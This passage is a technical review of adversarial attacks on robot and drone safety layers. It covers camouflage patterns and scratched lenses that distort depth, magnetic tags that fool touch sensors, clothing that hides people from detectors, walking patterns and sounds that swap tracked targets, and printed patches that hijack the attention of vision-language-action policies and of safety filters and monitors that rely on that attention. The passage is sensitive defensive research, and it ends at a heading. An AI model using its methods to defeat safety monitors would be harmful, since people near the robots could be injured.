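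*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) presents a textured covering that makes an object blend into the background in the depth image. When the researchers tested the covering on a full driving perception system, the system missed obstacles, which is more serious than getting a depth value wrong, and planned faulty paths. However, the planner is part of the policy, and a separate emergency brake with its own distance sensor might still have stopped the vehicle.

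A stereo camera needs the images from both lenses to compute depth, so the second lens is not a backup. In one test in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers damaged one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. In the affected part of the view, the camera measured a continuous surface about 2 metres away, when the true surface was 21 metres away. The test measured only depth, but a robot would probably stop for such a surface. This attack requires physical contact with the camera, whereas a pattern only has to be in view.

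### Magnetic interference with touch sensors

Touch sensors measure the force of contact once a robot has reached an object. A gripper uses the force reading to hold something firmly without crushing it, and a safety layer can use it to stop the robot on contact. In a magnetic touch sensor, a small magnet sits inside a soft pad above several magnetic field detectors. Pressing or dragging the pad moves the magnet, and software converts the change in the field into a force reading.

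Other magnets also affect the detectors. To correct for this, manufacturers subtract the readings of neighbouring detectors, which cancels any field that is about equal at both. The field of a small magnet weakens with the cube of the distance, so subtraction works well for distant magnets. The field of a magnet 10 centimetres away differs by about 6% between two detectors two millimetres apart. If the magnet is four millimetres from the nearer detector, the difference is about 70%, and subtraction leaves a large false signal.

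*PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) exploits this gap with a thin magnetic tag hidden under a label on an object. The attacker needs to know the sensor model and have brief access to the object, but never touches the robot or its software. In bench tests on the sensor later mounted on the robots, a small magnet produced a steady false force reading. Everyday electronics had no lasting effect, even earphones with a stronger field than the magnet.

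They then tested two robots. A Dofbot-Pi4B arm picked up and carried a small paper box, tightening or loosening its grip according to the measured force. A Unitree G1 humanoid moved its hand towards a vase, and a collision detector was supposed to stop the hand and withdraw it on contact. Both robots succeeded in all 20 trials without a tag. The effect of a tag depended on whether it raised or lowered the reading:

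| Robot | Reading too high | Reading too low |
|---|---|---|
| Dofbot-Pi4B arm | Treats the grip as secure too early and drops the box | Squeezes too hard and damages the box |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Withdraws before it touches the vase | Keeps pushing and knocks the vase over |

The G1 experiment directly tested a safety function, because the collision detector could trigger an emergency stop. Readings that were too high caused needless stops, and readings that were too low caused missed hazards. The detector normally reacted about 0.2 seconds after contact. With the tag, the hand kept pushing for roughly two seconds longer, until the vase fell. However, the detector was research software adapted from an open-source package, and it protected a vase rather than a person. It triggered at 1.5 to 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a smartphone, so even a small false force could affect it.

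The attack succeeded in more than 95% of trials when the gripper met the tag within 8 millimetres of the intended position, and less often at 9 millimetres. The 95% figure covers only the arm and only readings that were too high. Zhang and colleagues give no comparable rate for the missed collision on the humanoid, the result that matters most for safety.

The tag must also touch the sensor or come very close to it, so the sensor should still measure contact with an untagged object or person correctly. Each sensor model responds differently, and the attack does not directly apply to touch sensors that use light, electrical capacitance or electrical resistance. Robots that detect contact from joint torque do not rely on the affected signal, so Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the touch reading with joint torque or motor current.

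## Attacks on person detection and target tracking

A safety layer that treats people differently from pallets needs software that finds people in camera images and tracks them from one image to the next. An attacker can make that software miss a person, confuse two people or misjudge how far away someone is. Most of the evidence comes from detectors tested in isolation and from drones that follow a person.

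### From detection to track

Most systems work in two stages. First, a neural network called a *detector* examines each image separately. It draws a rectangle, or *bounding box*, around each person and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, often around 0.5.

The second stage, *association*, links the boxes over time. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, describe the usual method. For each person it already follows, the software predicts where the box should appear next, usually with a Kalman filter that assumes steady movement. It then compares each predicted box $P$ with each detected box $D$ by their overlap:

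$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap D)}{\text{area}(P \cup D)}$$

The overlap score ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. Two boxes of equal size, one offset sideways from the other by half a box width, score one third. Some trackers also compare the people's appearance. The software pairs boxes with people to minimize the total mismatch. The result is a *track*, a numbered record of one person's position and movement.

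*Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation* (2026) presents a ground robot that follows one tagged person using a standard detector and tracker, supported by LiDAR and a map. Purely visual trackers often lose the person or switch to someone else when an obstacle blocks the view, especially in crowds of people who look alike.

The harm from a tracking error depends on which values the safety layer uses from the track. Suppose the speed limit in Parma and colleagues' cell depended on a track, and a person two metres away was walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. The correct limit would be 1.41 m/s.

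| Tracking error | Protective stop | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the person, and nobody else is near | Does not trigger | None |
| The person's track is swapped with that of someone standing still | Triggers normally | 1.41 m/s if the formula assumes a fixed walking speed, about 2.6 m/s if it uses the tracked speed |
| The person seems twice as far away | May trigger too late | About 2.7 m/s |

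A swap does the least damage because the person's position still comes from the current image. Only the speed comes from the wrong history, and later images correct it.

The formula's 25-centimetre reserve allows for a slightly misplaced bounding box, but it does not help if the detector misses the person entirely. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes another mode, power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that the impact energy stays below a set limit. This speed restriction does not depend on detecting anyone, so it also reduces the harm from a missed detection.

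Detection errors could also affect the size of a guarded zone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) derives a proposed zone size from a heat map of where operators have stood. If the detector regularly missed people in one corner, the map would show that corner as emptier than it is. However, people review the proposed size in the risk assessment before they adopt it.

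### Patterns that hide people from detectors

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presented an early patch for hiding people from detectors, a square about 40 centimetres wide that a person holds in front of the body. With the patch digitally added to test photographs, the YOLOv2 detector found only 26% of the people it had found without it. It still found 87% with a patch of random noise, so most of the loss came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body. A printed version also worked on camera, but only when held in the right place, and the patch worked poorly against detectors of a different design.

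Researchers then moved the patterns onto clothing. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) reports that in outdoor videos of moving people, the shirt evaded detection 47% of the time, compared with 17% for a shirt with the earlier kind of patch. Success could still drop sharply when the camera saw the wearer from another angle, so Hu, Huang and colleagues covered whole garments with a pattern that works from several directions in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022).

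More recent clothing also defeats detectors with added defences. For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filmed two people turning in a circle in a patterned shirt and trousers. The clothes hid them from an undefended detector in about 96% of images and from each of nine defended versions in at least 64.8%. The defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on, because less of the pattern was visible.

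One of those defences was adversarial training, in which a detector learns from deliberately altered images. Clothes designed against the undefended detector hid the wearer from the adversarially trained one in only 5.5% of images. This rose to 64.8% when the clothes were designed to take the defence into account. A defence that performs well against existing patterns may therefore fail against an attacker who knows about it.

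These percentages overstate the danger to some safety layers. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if no box with a confidence above 0.5 overlapped the person's true box by more than half. A badly placed box therefore counted as a success, although a protective stop might still react to it.

Adding a thermal camera does not necessarily prevent these attacks. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing that misleads ordinary and thermal cameras together. Across four ways of combining the two images, it succeeded in 99.6% of digital tests and 71.0% of physical ones. One of the four used a separate detector for each camera, so a single garment could be a common cause of failure in both detectors.

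The attackers in these two clothing studies knew the internals of the detectors they targeted. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) notes that many deployed detectors reveal only their scores, which leaves a gap between controlled demonstrations and practical attacks. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, assume an attacker who sees only the final detections. Their patch worked better than earlier ones across several detectors.

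All of these studies tested detectors rather than robots. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, does list an attack on the vision system of iCub, a research humanoid. But misleading a robot's vision doesn't necessarily make its safety layer miss a person.

### Why a few detections can preserve a track

Trackers are designed to bridge short gaps in detection because other people and objects often block the camera's view. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an attack on the detector must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to influence a tracker. That allows only one detection in two seconds of video at 30 frames per second. At the 71% success rate of the visible-thermal clothing, the detector would still find the person in about 17 of the 60 frames, and at 96%, in two or three.

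Such averages do not show when the misses occur. A detector may find a turning wearer for a second and then miss them for several. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, explain that patterns designed one image at a time quickly lose their effect as the wearer moves and the cloth folds. They instead designed a shirt, trousers and hat for whole walking sequences, and report stable concealment in simulation and in indoor and outdoor recordings.

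A tracker can bridge gaps in detection only for a person it is already tracking. Many trackers wait for several detections before they start a new track, so that a single false detection does not create a track for someone who isn't there. If clothing hides someone from the moment they enter the scene, a few scattered detections may never start a track. Triggering a protective stop on every detection would make the robot react to the person sooner, but it would also cause more needless stops.

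### Swapped identities

Early attacks on trackers that follow several people mostly altered the video itself. Wang and colleagues review several and note how much control the attacker needs. One attack required the attacker to edit frames freely, and another worked only in digital tests with a single tracked object. AttrackZone, a physical attack, used a projector, needed dark surroundings, and applied only to certain single-object trackers.

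Wang and colleagues' own attack, AdvTraj, needs no pattern or equipment. The attacker walks near another person in a way that breaks the tracker's assumption of steady movement. The wrong pairing of boxes and people can then fit better than the right one, so the tracker assigns the attacker's identity to the other person.

In simulation, a white-box attacker with precise control of their movement succeeded in every trial against the SORT tracker. The same kind of attack succeeded in 45% to 93% of trials against five other trackers whose design the attacker did not know. People walking without computer guidance succeeded in 0% to 45% of trials, depending on the tracker and scene.

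Ordinary movement also caused identity swaps. In rooftop footage of two similarly dressed people crossing paths, a tracker called Deep OC-SORT swapped their identities in 14% of cases without an attack and 45% with one. Another tracker, StrongSORT, never swapped them in that scene. A safety layer that relies on identities therefore needs to tolerate swaps even when nobody is attacking it.

Wang and colleagues warn that a swap could make an autonomous car mistake an approaching pedestrian for one walking alongside. Their real-world tests used recorded video, including footage from a camera on a car, so no vehicle acted on the errors.

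### Sound that switches a drone's target

Many camera drones carry their camera on a *gimbal*, a motorised mount that keeps the picture steady. A gyroscope measures rotation, and the motors turn the camera to cancel it. Certain sounds can make the gyroscope give false readings. The motors then correct for movement that never happened, and the camera's view drifts. Trackers are designed for targets that move only a little between frames, so the drift can make the tracker switch to a different person.

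In *Banshee* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Li, Brewington and colleagues tested this attack on drones that follow a person or vehicle. In simulation, the drone ended up tracking the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and no target in another 18.6%. Without an attack, no tracker switched targets in more than 17.6% of trials, even in simulated wind.

| Test | Target switched | Target switched or lost |
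|---|---|---|
| Simulation, five trackers and two gimbals | 75.0% | 93.6% |
| All physical tests | 79.1% | 95.5% |
| Physical tests in flight only | 60% | 80% |

The headline success rate of 95.5% counts both switches and losses. It comes mostly from trials with a drone on a raised platform and tracking software the researchers chose, running on a small computer. Only ten of the 110 physical trials took place in flight against the commercial drone's own tracker. Six of those ended in a switch and two in a loss.

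The attacker does not need access to the drone's video or tracking software, but the main version of the attack makes other heavy demands:

- The attacker obtains an identical gimbal and studies its response in advance.
- The attacker has physical access to the drone and attaches a device that produces the sound and measures the camera's orientation.
- Sensors follow the positions of the drone and both possible targets throughout the attack.
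- The second target stays close to the first, with no other people or vehicles nearby.

Li and colleagues also showed that the attack can work without physical contact with the drone, but their loudspeaker was only about ten centimetres from the gimbal. The conference's reviewers noted that the flight tests covered few targets in controlled scenes, and questioned whether other gimbal designs would respond the same way.

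The difference between a lost and a switched target matters for safety because the software can detect when a track ends and make the drone hover, but a switch gives no such warning. The tracker's confidence stayed about the same after successful attacks. Trackers that compare appearance, which should help them tell people apart, switched more often in simulation than those that relied mainly on motion. Li and colleagues explain that features designed to maintain a track can also preserve a corrupted one. Limiting how fast the gimbal could turn made the attack less successful.

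### An umbrella that makes a drone come closer

Many following drones estimate distance from the size of the bounding box. For a person of height $H$ and a camera with focal length $f$ in pixels, a box $b$ pixels high implies a distance of

$$Z = \frac{fH}{b}$$

The drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. If the box shrinks to half its height while the person stands still, the drone behaves as if the person had moved twice as far away. It flies towards them until the box returns to its original size, which happens at half the original distance.

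*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks a drone's person tracker with a patterned umbrella. When the person being followed opens it towards the drone, the tracker's box shrinks from the whole person to a small part of the pattern. Because the box stays on the target, the drone keeps following instead of searching for a lost person.

The white-box tests used four tracking models and seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. For safety, the drone was not flown. Instead, a person carried it towards the target until the box regained its original size. An umbrella designed to keep working at close range brought the drone within half a metre in every run, for both models tested with it, while simpler patterns never brought it that close. Xie and colleagues also report high success rates for reaching nine or six metres, but some runs began that close.

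They then flew three commercial drones whose tracking software they did not know, ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 80% |

Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns transfer poorly to unknown trackers. They suspect that the two smaller drones, unlike the Mini 4 Pro, do not check the tracking state.

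Xie and colleagues tested the attack against three existing countermeasures. PercepGuard checks whether the box moves and changes size like a pedestrian's. Its alarm rate was 60.7% for the basic attack but 2.8% for a version designed to evade it. VOGUES compares the tracker's output with a separate person detector and an estimate of the person's pose. Adapting the attack lowered VOGUES's alarm rate from 88.8% to 52.4%. An ordinary umbrella set off VOGUES 66.3% of the time, so the drone's operator could not treat every alarm as an attack.

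The third countermeasure, VisionGuard, monitors the drone's own motion for unexpected changes. In a short simulated flight, it missed the attack at every alarm setting tested, even those that caused false alarms during normal tracking. None of the three countermeasures checked the distance with a second sensor.

### When a safety layer uses the same tracker

The trackers in the drone studies determine whom the drone follows, so they are part of the policy and not certified safety functions. The attacks therefore do not show that a certified safety layer would fail. A separate distance sensor could still stop a drone that a false box had steered towards a person. But no other system stopped the DJI Neo and HoverAir in time in the flights where they came within half a metre.

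The danger grows if a safety layer uses the same bounding box as the policy, because one false input can then cause both an unsafe command and the failure to block it. Suppose a robot should stop one metre from the person it follows, and both its policy and its safety layer estimate distance from the height of the box. If the box shrinks to half its correct height, the policy moves the robot too close, and the safety layer does not stop it until it is half a metre away.

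If the safety layer lets the robot approach its owner more closely than a stranger, a switched target could cause it to apply the owner's smaller margin to a stranger. The switch matters less if the layer keeps the same distance from everyone. In *TRACE* (2026), for example, a method for robots that follow people, the risk estimate depends on the software's estimate of who each person is. The method offers no formal guarantee and gives no warning when its check fails to trigger.

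Losing the target is a more ordinary problem. In simulations for *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a bump that put the target out of view reduced each model's success at following by 81% to 95%. A robot that stopped whenever it lost its target would often stop needlessly, but one that kept moving would need another way to detect people.

Neither drone attack applies directly to every robot. Banshee depends on a motorised camera mount, which a fixed camera above a robot cell lacks. FlyTrap depends on the drone using the box to estimate distance, so it would not directly change a distance measured by LiDAR or radar. The clothing attacks are more relevant to a fixed camera, but those studies did not measure whether a robot slowed or stopped for the wearer. They also tested only cameras, so they give no evidence that the clothes would hide someone from the radar in a cell like Parma and colleagues'.

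## Safety filters that read the policy's own attention

Unlike a following drone, a robot arm has to touch something. To pick up a bowl, it must touch the bowl and avoid everything else on the table. A safety filter that keeps the arm away from every object would also keep it away from the bowl, so the filter needs a way to identify the target.

Several recent filters solve this by exempting certain objects or regions. *WBAG* (2026) describes a filter that protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Its *obstacle set*, the objects the filter currently keeps the robot away from, leaves out anything the task requires the robot to touch. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) treat everything their LiDAR sensors and stereo cameras detect as an obstacle, except inside boxes around the object to pick up and the place to put it down.

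If a filter fails to exempt the target, the arm stops short and the task fails. If it exempts the wrong object, it no longer stops the arm from hitting that object, so safety depends on how the filter identifies the target.

### Naming one obstacle at the start

AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues added to VLA policies, identifies the obstacle instead of the target. A separate vision-language model must name a single obstacle, such as "red milk carton". A detector finds that object in the image, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). The filter then keeps the robot's hand away from that one ellipsoid.

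Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they built by adding obstacles to existing tabletop tasks. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles into its path. They attribute some of the remaining collisions to the model naming the wrong obstacle, and others to errors in locating the obstacle or to parts of the arm that the filter does not cover.

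The naming step took about 1.1 seconds on a laptop in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), but the robot needed a new command every 0.05 seconds. AEGIS therefore names and locates the obstacle only once, so its estimate goes out of date if the obstacle moves.

Agarwal keeps the single naming step but then tracks the obstacle in the camera image. Across six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, collisions occurred in 65.6% of episodes without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the new filter. The new filter also protects the wrist and forearm, so the improvement does not come from tracking alone. On a small physical arm, contact with the obstacle fell from 11 to 3 of 16 episodes.

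Tracking keeps the object's position current but cannot correct a wrong name. In six of 624 simulated episodes, the model gave the same plausible but incorrect name, and the filter guarded a different object. This error did not show up in the overall collision rate, which was the same as with a corrected description.

### How KNOWS finds the target

KNOWS, a filter by Park and colleagues, identifies the object that the policy is reaching for and treats every other tracked object as an obstacle. It therefore guards objects that nobody thought to name as hazards, which AEGIS leaves unguarded, provided the tracker includes them.

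The target comes from the policy's attention. A transformer model contains many *attention heads*, each computing its own weights over the input. Park and colleagues recorded every head of the VLA policy $\pi_{0.5}$ during four episodes. They chose the head that focused most strongly on the relevant object, which was the target while the robot reached for it and the destination while the robot put the target down. They used this head in all their main experiments and did not retrain the policy.

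When an episode begins, a segmentation model outlines each movable object in the camera images. The software uses depth data to convert the outlines into points in space, then fits an ellipsoid around each object. After that, it updates only the ellipsoid's centre at every control step. If the arm hides an object, the software keeps the object's last known position. It also compares colours so that two objects do not swap identities, an error that attackers have caused in person trackers.

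Next, the software works out how much attention each object receives. The policy divides the image into a grid, and the chosen head assigns a weight to each square. An object that covers half of a square receives half of that square's weight. Attention in a single image is noisy, so the software adds up the weights over a window of recent steps.

A large or nearby object could collect the most attention simply by filling more of the image. KNOWS corrects for this by dividing by the area:

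$$d_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}}{\sum_t A_{i,t}}$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the attention on object $i$ at step $t$, $A_{i,t}$ is the object's area in the image, and both sums run over the window. $d_i$ is the object's attention density.

The object with the highest density becomes the target only if it leads the runner-up by at least a set threshold $\delta$:

$$d_{(1)} - d_{(2)} \ge \delta$$

The following numbers are invented to show a normal selection. The robot has to pick up a bowl, and the threshold is 0.05.

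| Object | Attention over the window | Area over the window (thousands of pixels) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 2.4 | 12 | 0.20 | Target, no constraint |
| Milk carton | 1.5 | 30 | 0.05 | Obstacle |
| Tray | 3.0 | 60 | 0.05 | Obstacle |

The tray has the most total attention, but the bowl's attention density is four times the tray's. The bowl's lead of 0.15 exceeds the threshold, so KNOWS removes the bowl from the obstacle set. If the bowl's density were only 0.08, its lead would be 0.03, and all three objects would remain obstacles.

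The last step applies a control barrier function (CBF) to every object $j$ still in the obstacle set:

$$h_j(t+1) \ge (1-\gamma_h)\,h_j(t)$$

This is the step-by-step form of the earlier CBF condition. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.2, a 10 cm margin may shrink by at most 2 cm in one step. The hand's movement must satisfy the condition for all obstacles at once. The condition doesn't apply to the target, so the hand can close around it.

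If no movement satisfies every condition, KNOWS stops the robot, whereas Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original command, leaving the robot unprotected for that step. Park and colleagues describe their margin as practical rather than a formal proof of safety, because their formula relaxes a stricter test for whether two ellipsoids are apart.

### Results with moving obstacles

Park and colleagues added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that moved in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. They compared KNOWS with the basic filter described earlier, which kept using each obstacle's starting position.

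| Task group | Collisions without a filter | Collisions with a fixed initial estimate | Collisions with KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layout | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| Varied target object | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Varied instruction | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% |
| Long tasks | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% |
| Average | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |

On average, KNOWS's collision rate was about 44 percentage points lower than that of the filter with the fixed estimate. The share of episodes the robot completed without a collision rose from 25.5% to 55.8%.

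However, KNOWS differs from the basic filter in two ways. It updates the objects' positions, and it uses attention to choose which objects count as obstacles. The experiment does not test these differences separately, so attention may account for little of the gain. Agarwal's results show that a filter can also follow a moving obstacle without reading the policy's attention.

With stationary obstacles, where updated positions matter less, KNOWS collided in 27.4% of episodes on average, compared with 20.8% for the basic filter. The gap was largest in long tasks with an obstacle in the robot's path, at 39.5% against 14.0%. The basic filter had an advantage because the simulator gave it the correct obstacle. Park and colleagues report collisions and completed tasks but not how often KNOWS picked the wrong target, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

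KNOWS adds an average of 49.3 milliseconds to each control step. Outlining the objects takes 19.3 milliseconds, while reading the attention takes only 0.8 because the policy has already done most of the calculation. At 20 commands per second, the robot has 50 milliseconds per step, so the filter barely keeps up even on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors. Adding a separate person detector would require a lighter object tracker or more computing power.

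Park and colleagues also list several limits:

- The filter protects only the robot's hand, so the elbow or upper arm can still hit something.
- Errors in the depth data can make an ellipsoid too small or too large, and the tracker can confuse objects that block one another.
- The filter controls where the hand should go, while separate software moves the joints and may not follow the command exactly.

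All of the results come from simulation, and none of the tests included a person.

### Attention as a warning signal

Attention can also indicate that a policy is about to fail. Park and colleagues recorded it during 80 long tasks, 44 of which succeeded, but did not use it to control the filter. They measured the attention density on the target early in each episode. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success would have the higher density about 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Attention on the destination at the same stage predicted almost nothing, so the useful signal was specific to the target.

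Attention on the target tended to be weaker in the episodes that later failed, so the KNOWS filter may get its poorest information when the policy is performing badly.

Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, built a monitor for robots that follow written directions through a building. On a normal route, the attention of certain attention heads moves along the instruction as the robot advances, but it spreads out when the robot loses its way. The monitor tracks three of the model's 1,024 heads and raises an alarm if the spread stays high relative to its recent average for nine steps in a row. The robot then returns to its last good position.

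In simulation, the monitor detected 44.6% of the episodes in which the robot went off course and raised a false alarm in 11.7% of normal ones. A simpler check for whether the robot had stopped making progress detected 24.5%, with 4.8% false alarms. Jeong and colleagues studied the model's ordinary mistakes, so their results do not show whether the monitor would detect an attack. The monitor also missed more than half of those mistakes, so it could not serve as a robot's only safeguard.

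### Printed patches that draw attention away

KNOWS depends on the policy attending to the object it is acting on. Researchers have used adversarial patches to stop policies from attending to that object, but measured the effect on the policies, not on a safety filter.

Yin and Zhang (2026) ran the largest physical test in *VLAGuard*. They assumed white-box access to the policy and placed printed patches in the robot's workspace. In simulation, a widely used policy called OpenVLA failed in 23.2% of episodes without a patch, 49.5% with a random pattern and 100% with a patch designed for the attack. From the first step, the policy's attention stayed on the designed patch instead of the gripper and the target.

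The defence retrains the part of the policy that processes images. One copy of the policy stays fixed and processes normal images. A second copy processes the same scenes with patches added and is trained to match the first copy's attention, both at each moment and in how it shifts over time. Training also keeps the second copy's description of the scene close to the original. The retrained policy needs no extra computation when the robot runs.

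With this defence, the simulated failure rate under attack fell to 25.9%, even though Yin and Zhang redesigned the patches against the defended policy. Without the step that matches attention at each moment, the rate was 87.5%, which suggests that protecting attention accounted for much of the reduction.

They then ran 2,000 trials on a physical tabletop arm, covering five tasks and four conditions. Each figure below comes from 500 trials:

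| Condition | Task success |
|---|---|
| No patch, original policy | 71.6% |
| Patch, original policy | 23.0% |
| Patch, earlier defence | 40.6% |
| Patch, new defence | 67.4% |

The defence recovered most of the lost performance, but Yin and Zhang measured only whether the robot completed its task. Keeping attention on the right object might also help a filter like KNOWS, though their trials did not include a safety filter or count missed hazards.

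*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that attention collapses onto a patch. In both studies, the designed patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 24.4 to 64.2 percentage points more than a random one, depending on the task group. These results match so closely that the studies may share data, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

*DRIFT* (2026) measured the shift in attention directly in another policy, $\pi_0$, using the attention linked to the word "bowl" in an instruction to pick one up. The area where the patch would go received 1.7% of that attention in a normal image. With the patch in place, it received 28% to 33% during the first three steps of a failed attempt, eight to nine times what its size alone would predict. The robot closed its gripper almost immediately, without approaching the bowl.

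A patch can also redirect a policy towards a different object. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied policies that produce intermediate reasoning, such as the location of the target, before they act. Their printed patches changed this reasoning and made the robot carry out a behaviour the attacker had chosen, without changing the user's instruction. They mainly assumed white-box access. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes another attack that disrupts how the robot handles a particular object in the task.

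An experiment without patches helps explain why the instruction does not always prevent this. Huang and colleagues gave three policies the instruction for one task and the reasoning for another. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. In the other two policies, the instruction and the reasoning had roughly equal influence. A policy can therefore reach for an object the user did not ask for.

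### If the filter classes a person as the target

KNOWS removes the constraint from whatever object the policy appears to be reaching for, without checking whether it is the right target. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter instead uses the task description to determine which objects to exempt, so it can block the policy from touching the wrong one. In simulated tasks with varied target objects, their filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 26.8% to 94.2%, but task success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some tasks failed because the policy tried to pick up the wrong object and the filter prevented contact.

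If the tracker included a person among its objects, and the policy's attention favoured that person by a clear margin, KNOWS would likewise class the person as the target and drop its constraint on them. This is worse than overestimating the person's distance, which would still lead the filter to slow the robot, although too late. Without the constraint, the filter would not slow the robot for that person at all.

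The robot would harm the person only if the policy also moved it towards them. But KNOWS uses attention because it shows where the policy is heading, so the dangerous movement and the missing constraint could well occur together, as a common-cause failure.

Even without an attacker, a filter working as designed might exempt a person it should protect. Park and colleagues chose an attention head that attends to the destination when the robot puts an object down. If the robot hands someone a cup, the destination is that person's hand.

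The published version of KNOWS has a more basic gap, which is that it might never add a person to the obstacle set. Park and colleagues mention people entering the workspace as a reason to keep updating the set, but they trained their tracker to outline objects that a robot can manipulate. If the tracker didn't outline a person, the filter would have no constraint for that person in the first place.

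No published study appears to have tested whether an attention-based filter would classify a person as the target. The patch studies are not enough to tell, because a patch that draws attention does not necessarily change the filter's choice. *DRIFT*, for example, averaged the attention linked to one word over all heads, while KNOWS uses a single head and counts only attention on tracked objects.

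*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) tested other false inputs on a simulated humanoid's working filters, adding random errors to the distances they received or delaying the data by up to ten simulation steps. It did not change which object the filters treated as the target. Bao and colleagues attacked humanoid filters with ordinary task requests, not false perception.

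### Keeping people in the obstacle set

KNOWS already has a fallback for unclear attention. If no object leads the others in attention by enough, the filter excludes nothing, so the constraint for a tracked person would stay in place. The robot also cannot reach its real target until its attention becomes clearer, so it stops needlessly. Requiring a larger lead would make wrong exemptions rarer but cause more of these stops.

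The fallback does not help when attention is strongly focused on the wrong object. The lead measures how strongly attention favours one object, so strong focus on a person would pass the test as easily as strong focus on a bowl. Jeong and colleagues' monitor has a similar limit, because it responds to attention that spreads out.

The filter could catch some of these errors by comparing the selected target with the object named in the instruction and excluding nothing if they differ. Park and colleagues did not try this, and it would not help in a handover, where the instruction may name a person.

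A simpler protection is a rule that people always stay in the obstacle set, whatever the attention shows:

$$\text{obstacle set} = (\text{tracked objects} \setminus \{\text{target}\}) \cup \{\text{all detected people}\}$$

The filter would choose its target as before, then restore protection for any person it had exempted. KNOWS does not include this rule. In tasks that involve only objects, the rule should interfere little with the task, because the robot has no reason to touch anyone.

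Handovers are harder, since a strict minimum distance could prevent the robot from delivering the object. Agarwal notes that tasks requiring contact with a hazard need a constraint other than a keep-out region. When the robot hands an object to a person, the filter could replace the minimum distance with a speed limit low enough to make contact safe, as in power and force limiting. The robot could also stop a short distance away and let the person take the object.

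The rule works only if the robot detects the person, so it relies on the person detector instead of the policy's attention, and patterned clothing can fool that detector. The rule also has to cover areas that the filter exempts. Wilkinson and colleagues clear part of their obstacle map so that the robot can reach its target, and a hand inside that area could disappear from the map too. Their physical arm avoided a person who repeatedly entered the workspace, but they do not report a test with a hand inside the cleared area. To protect that hand, the filter would have to add people back to the map after clearing the area.

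## Monitors that judge a predicted future or a camera scene

Attention gives a filter an indirect hint of what a policy will do next. A *world-action model* gives a more direct hint because it predicts a short future along with each action, either as video frames or in a compressed form. If the predicted frames show the gripper hitting someone's hand, a monitor could stop the robot before it moves.

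Suppose a hand is resting beside the cup that a robot is about to pick up. If false camera data corrupts the prediction, the hand may be missing from the predicted frames. Or the frames may plausibly show the gripper passing safely around the hand, while the actual command drives the gripper into it. In both cases the monitor approves the movement. Other monitors skip the prediction and ask a vision-language model whether the current scene or command is safe, so they depend on the camera image in a different way.

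### What a monitor can check

World-action models differ in what they offer a monitor. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, describe models that predict the future first and derive the action from it, and others that produce both together. Some models learn by predicting futures during training but output only an action when the robot runs, so a monitor has no prediction to inspect. Where a prediction exists, they write the proposed check as

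$$\text{safe} = M(z, g)$$

where $z$ is the predicted future and $g$ the instruction. The action is missing from this formula. The monitor $M$ has to assume that the robot will do what the prediction shows.

Planners could also rely on predictions, as Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) note in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*. A planner of this kind predicts the outcome of several candidate actions and chooses the best. They argue that systems that rely on predictions are more exposed than an ordinary policy, because a policy keeps correcting its course as it sees the results of its movements, while a safety gate that decides from a prediction has no real outcome to compare the prediction with.

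### Attacks that corrupt the prediction

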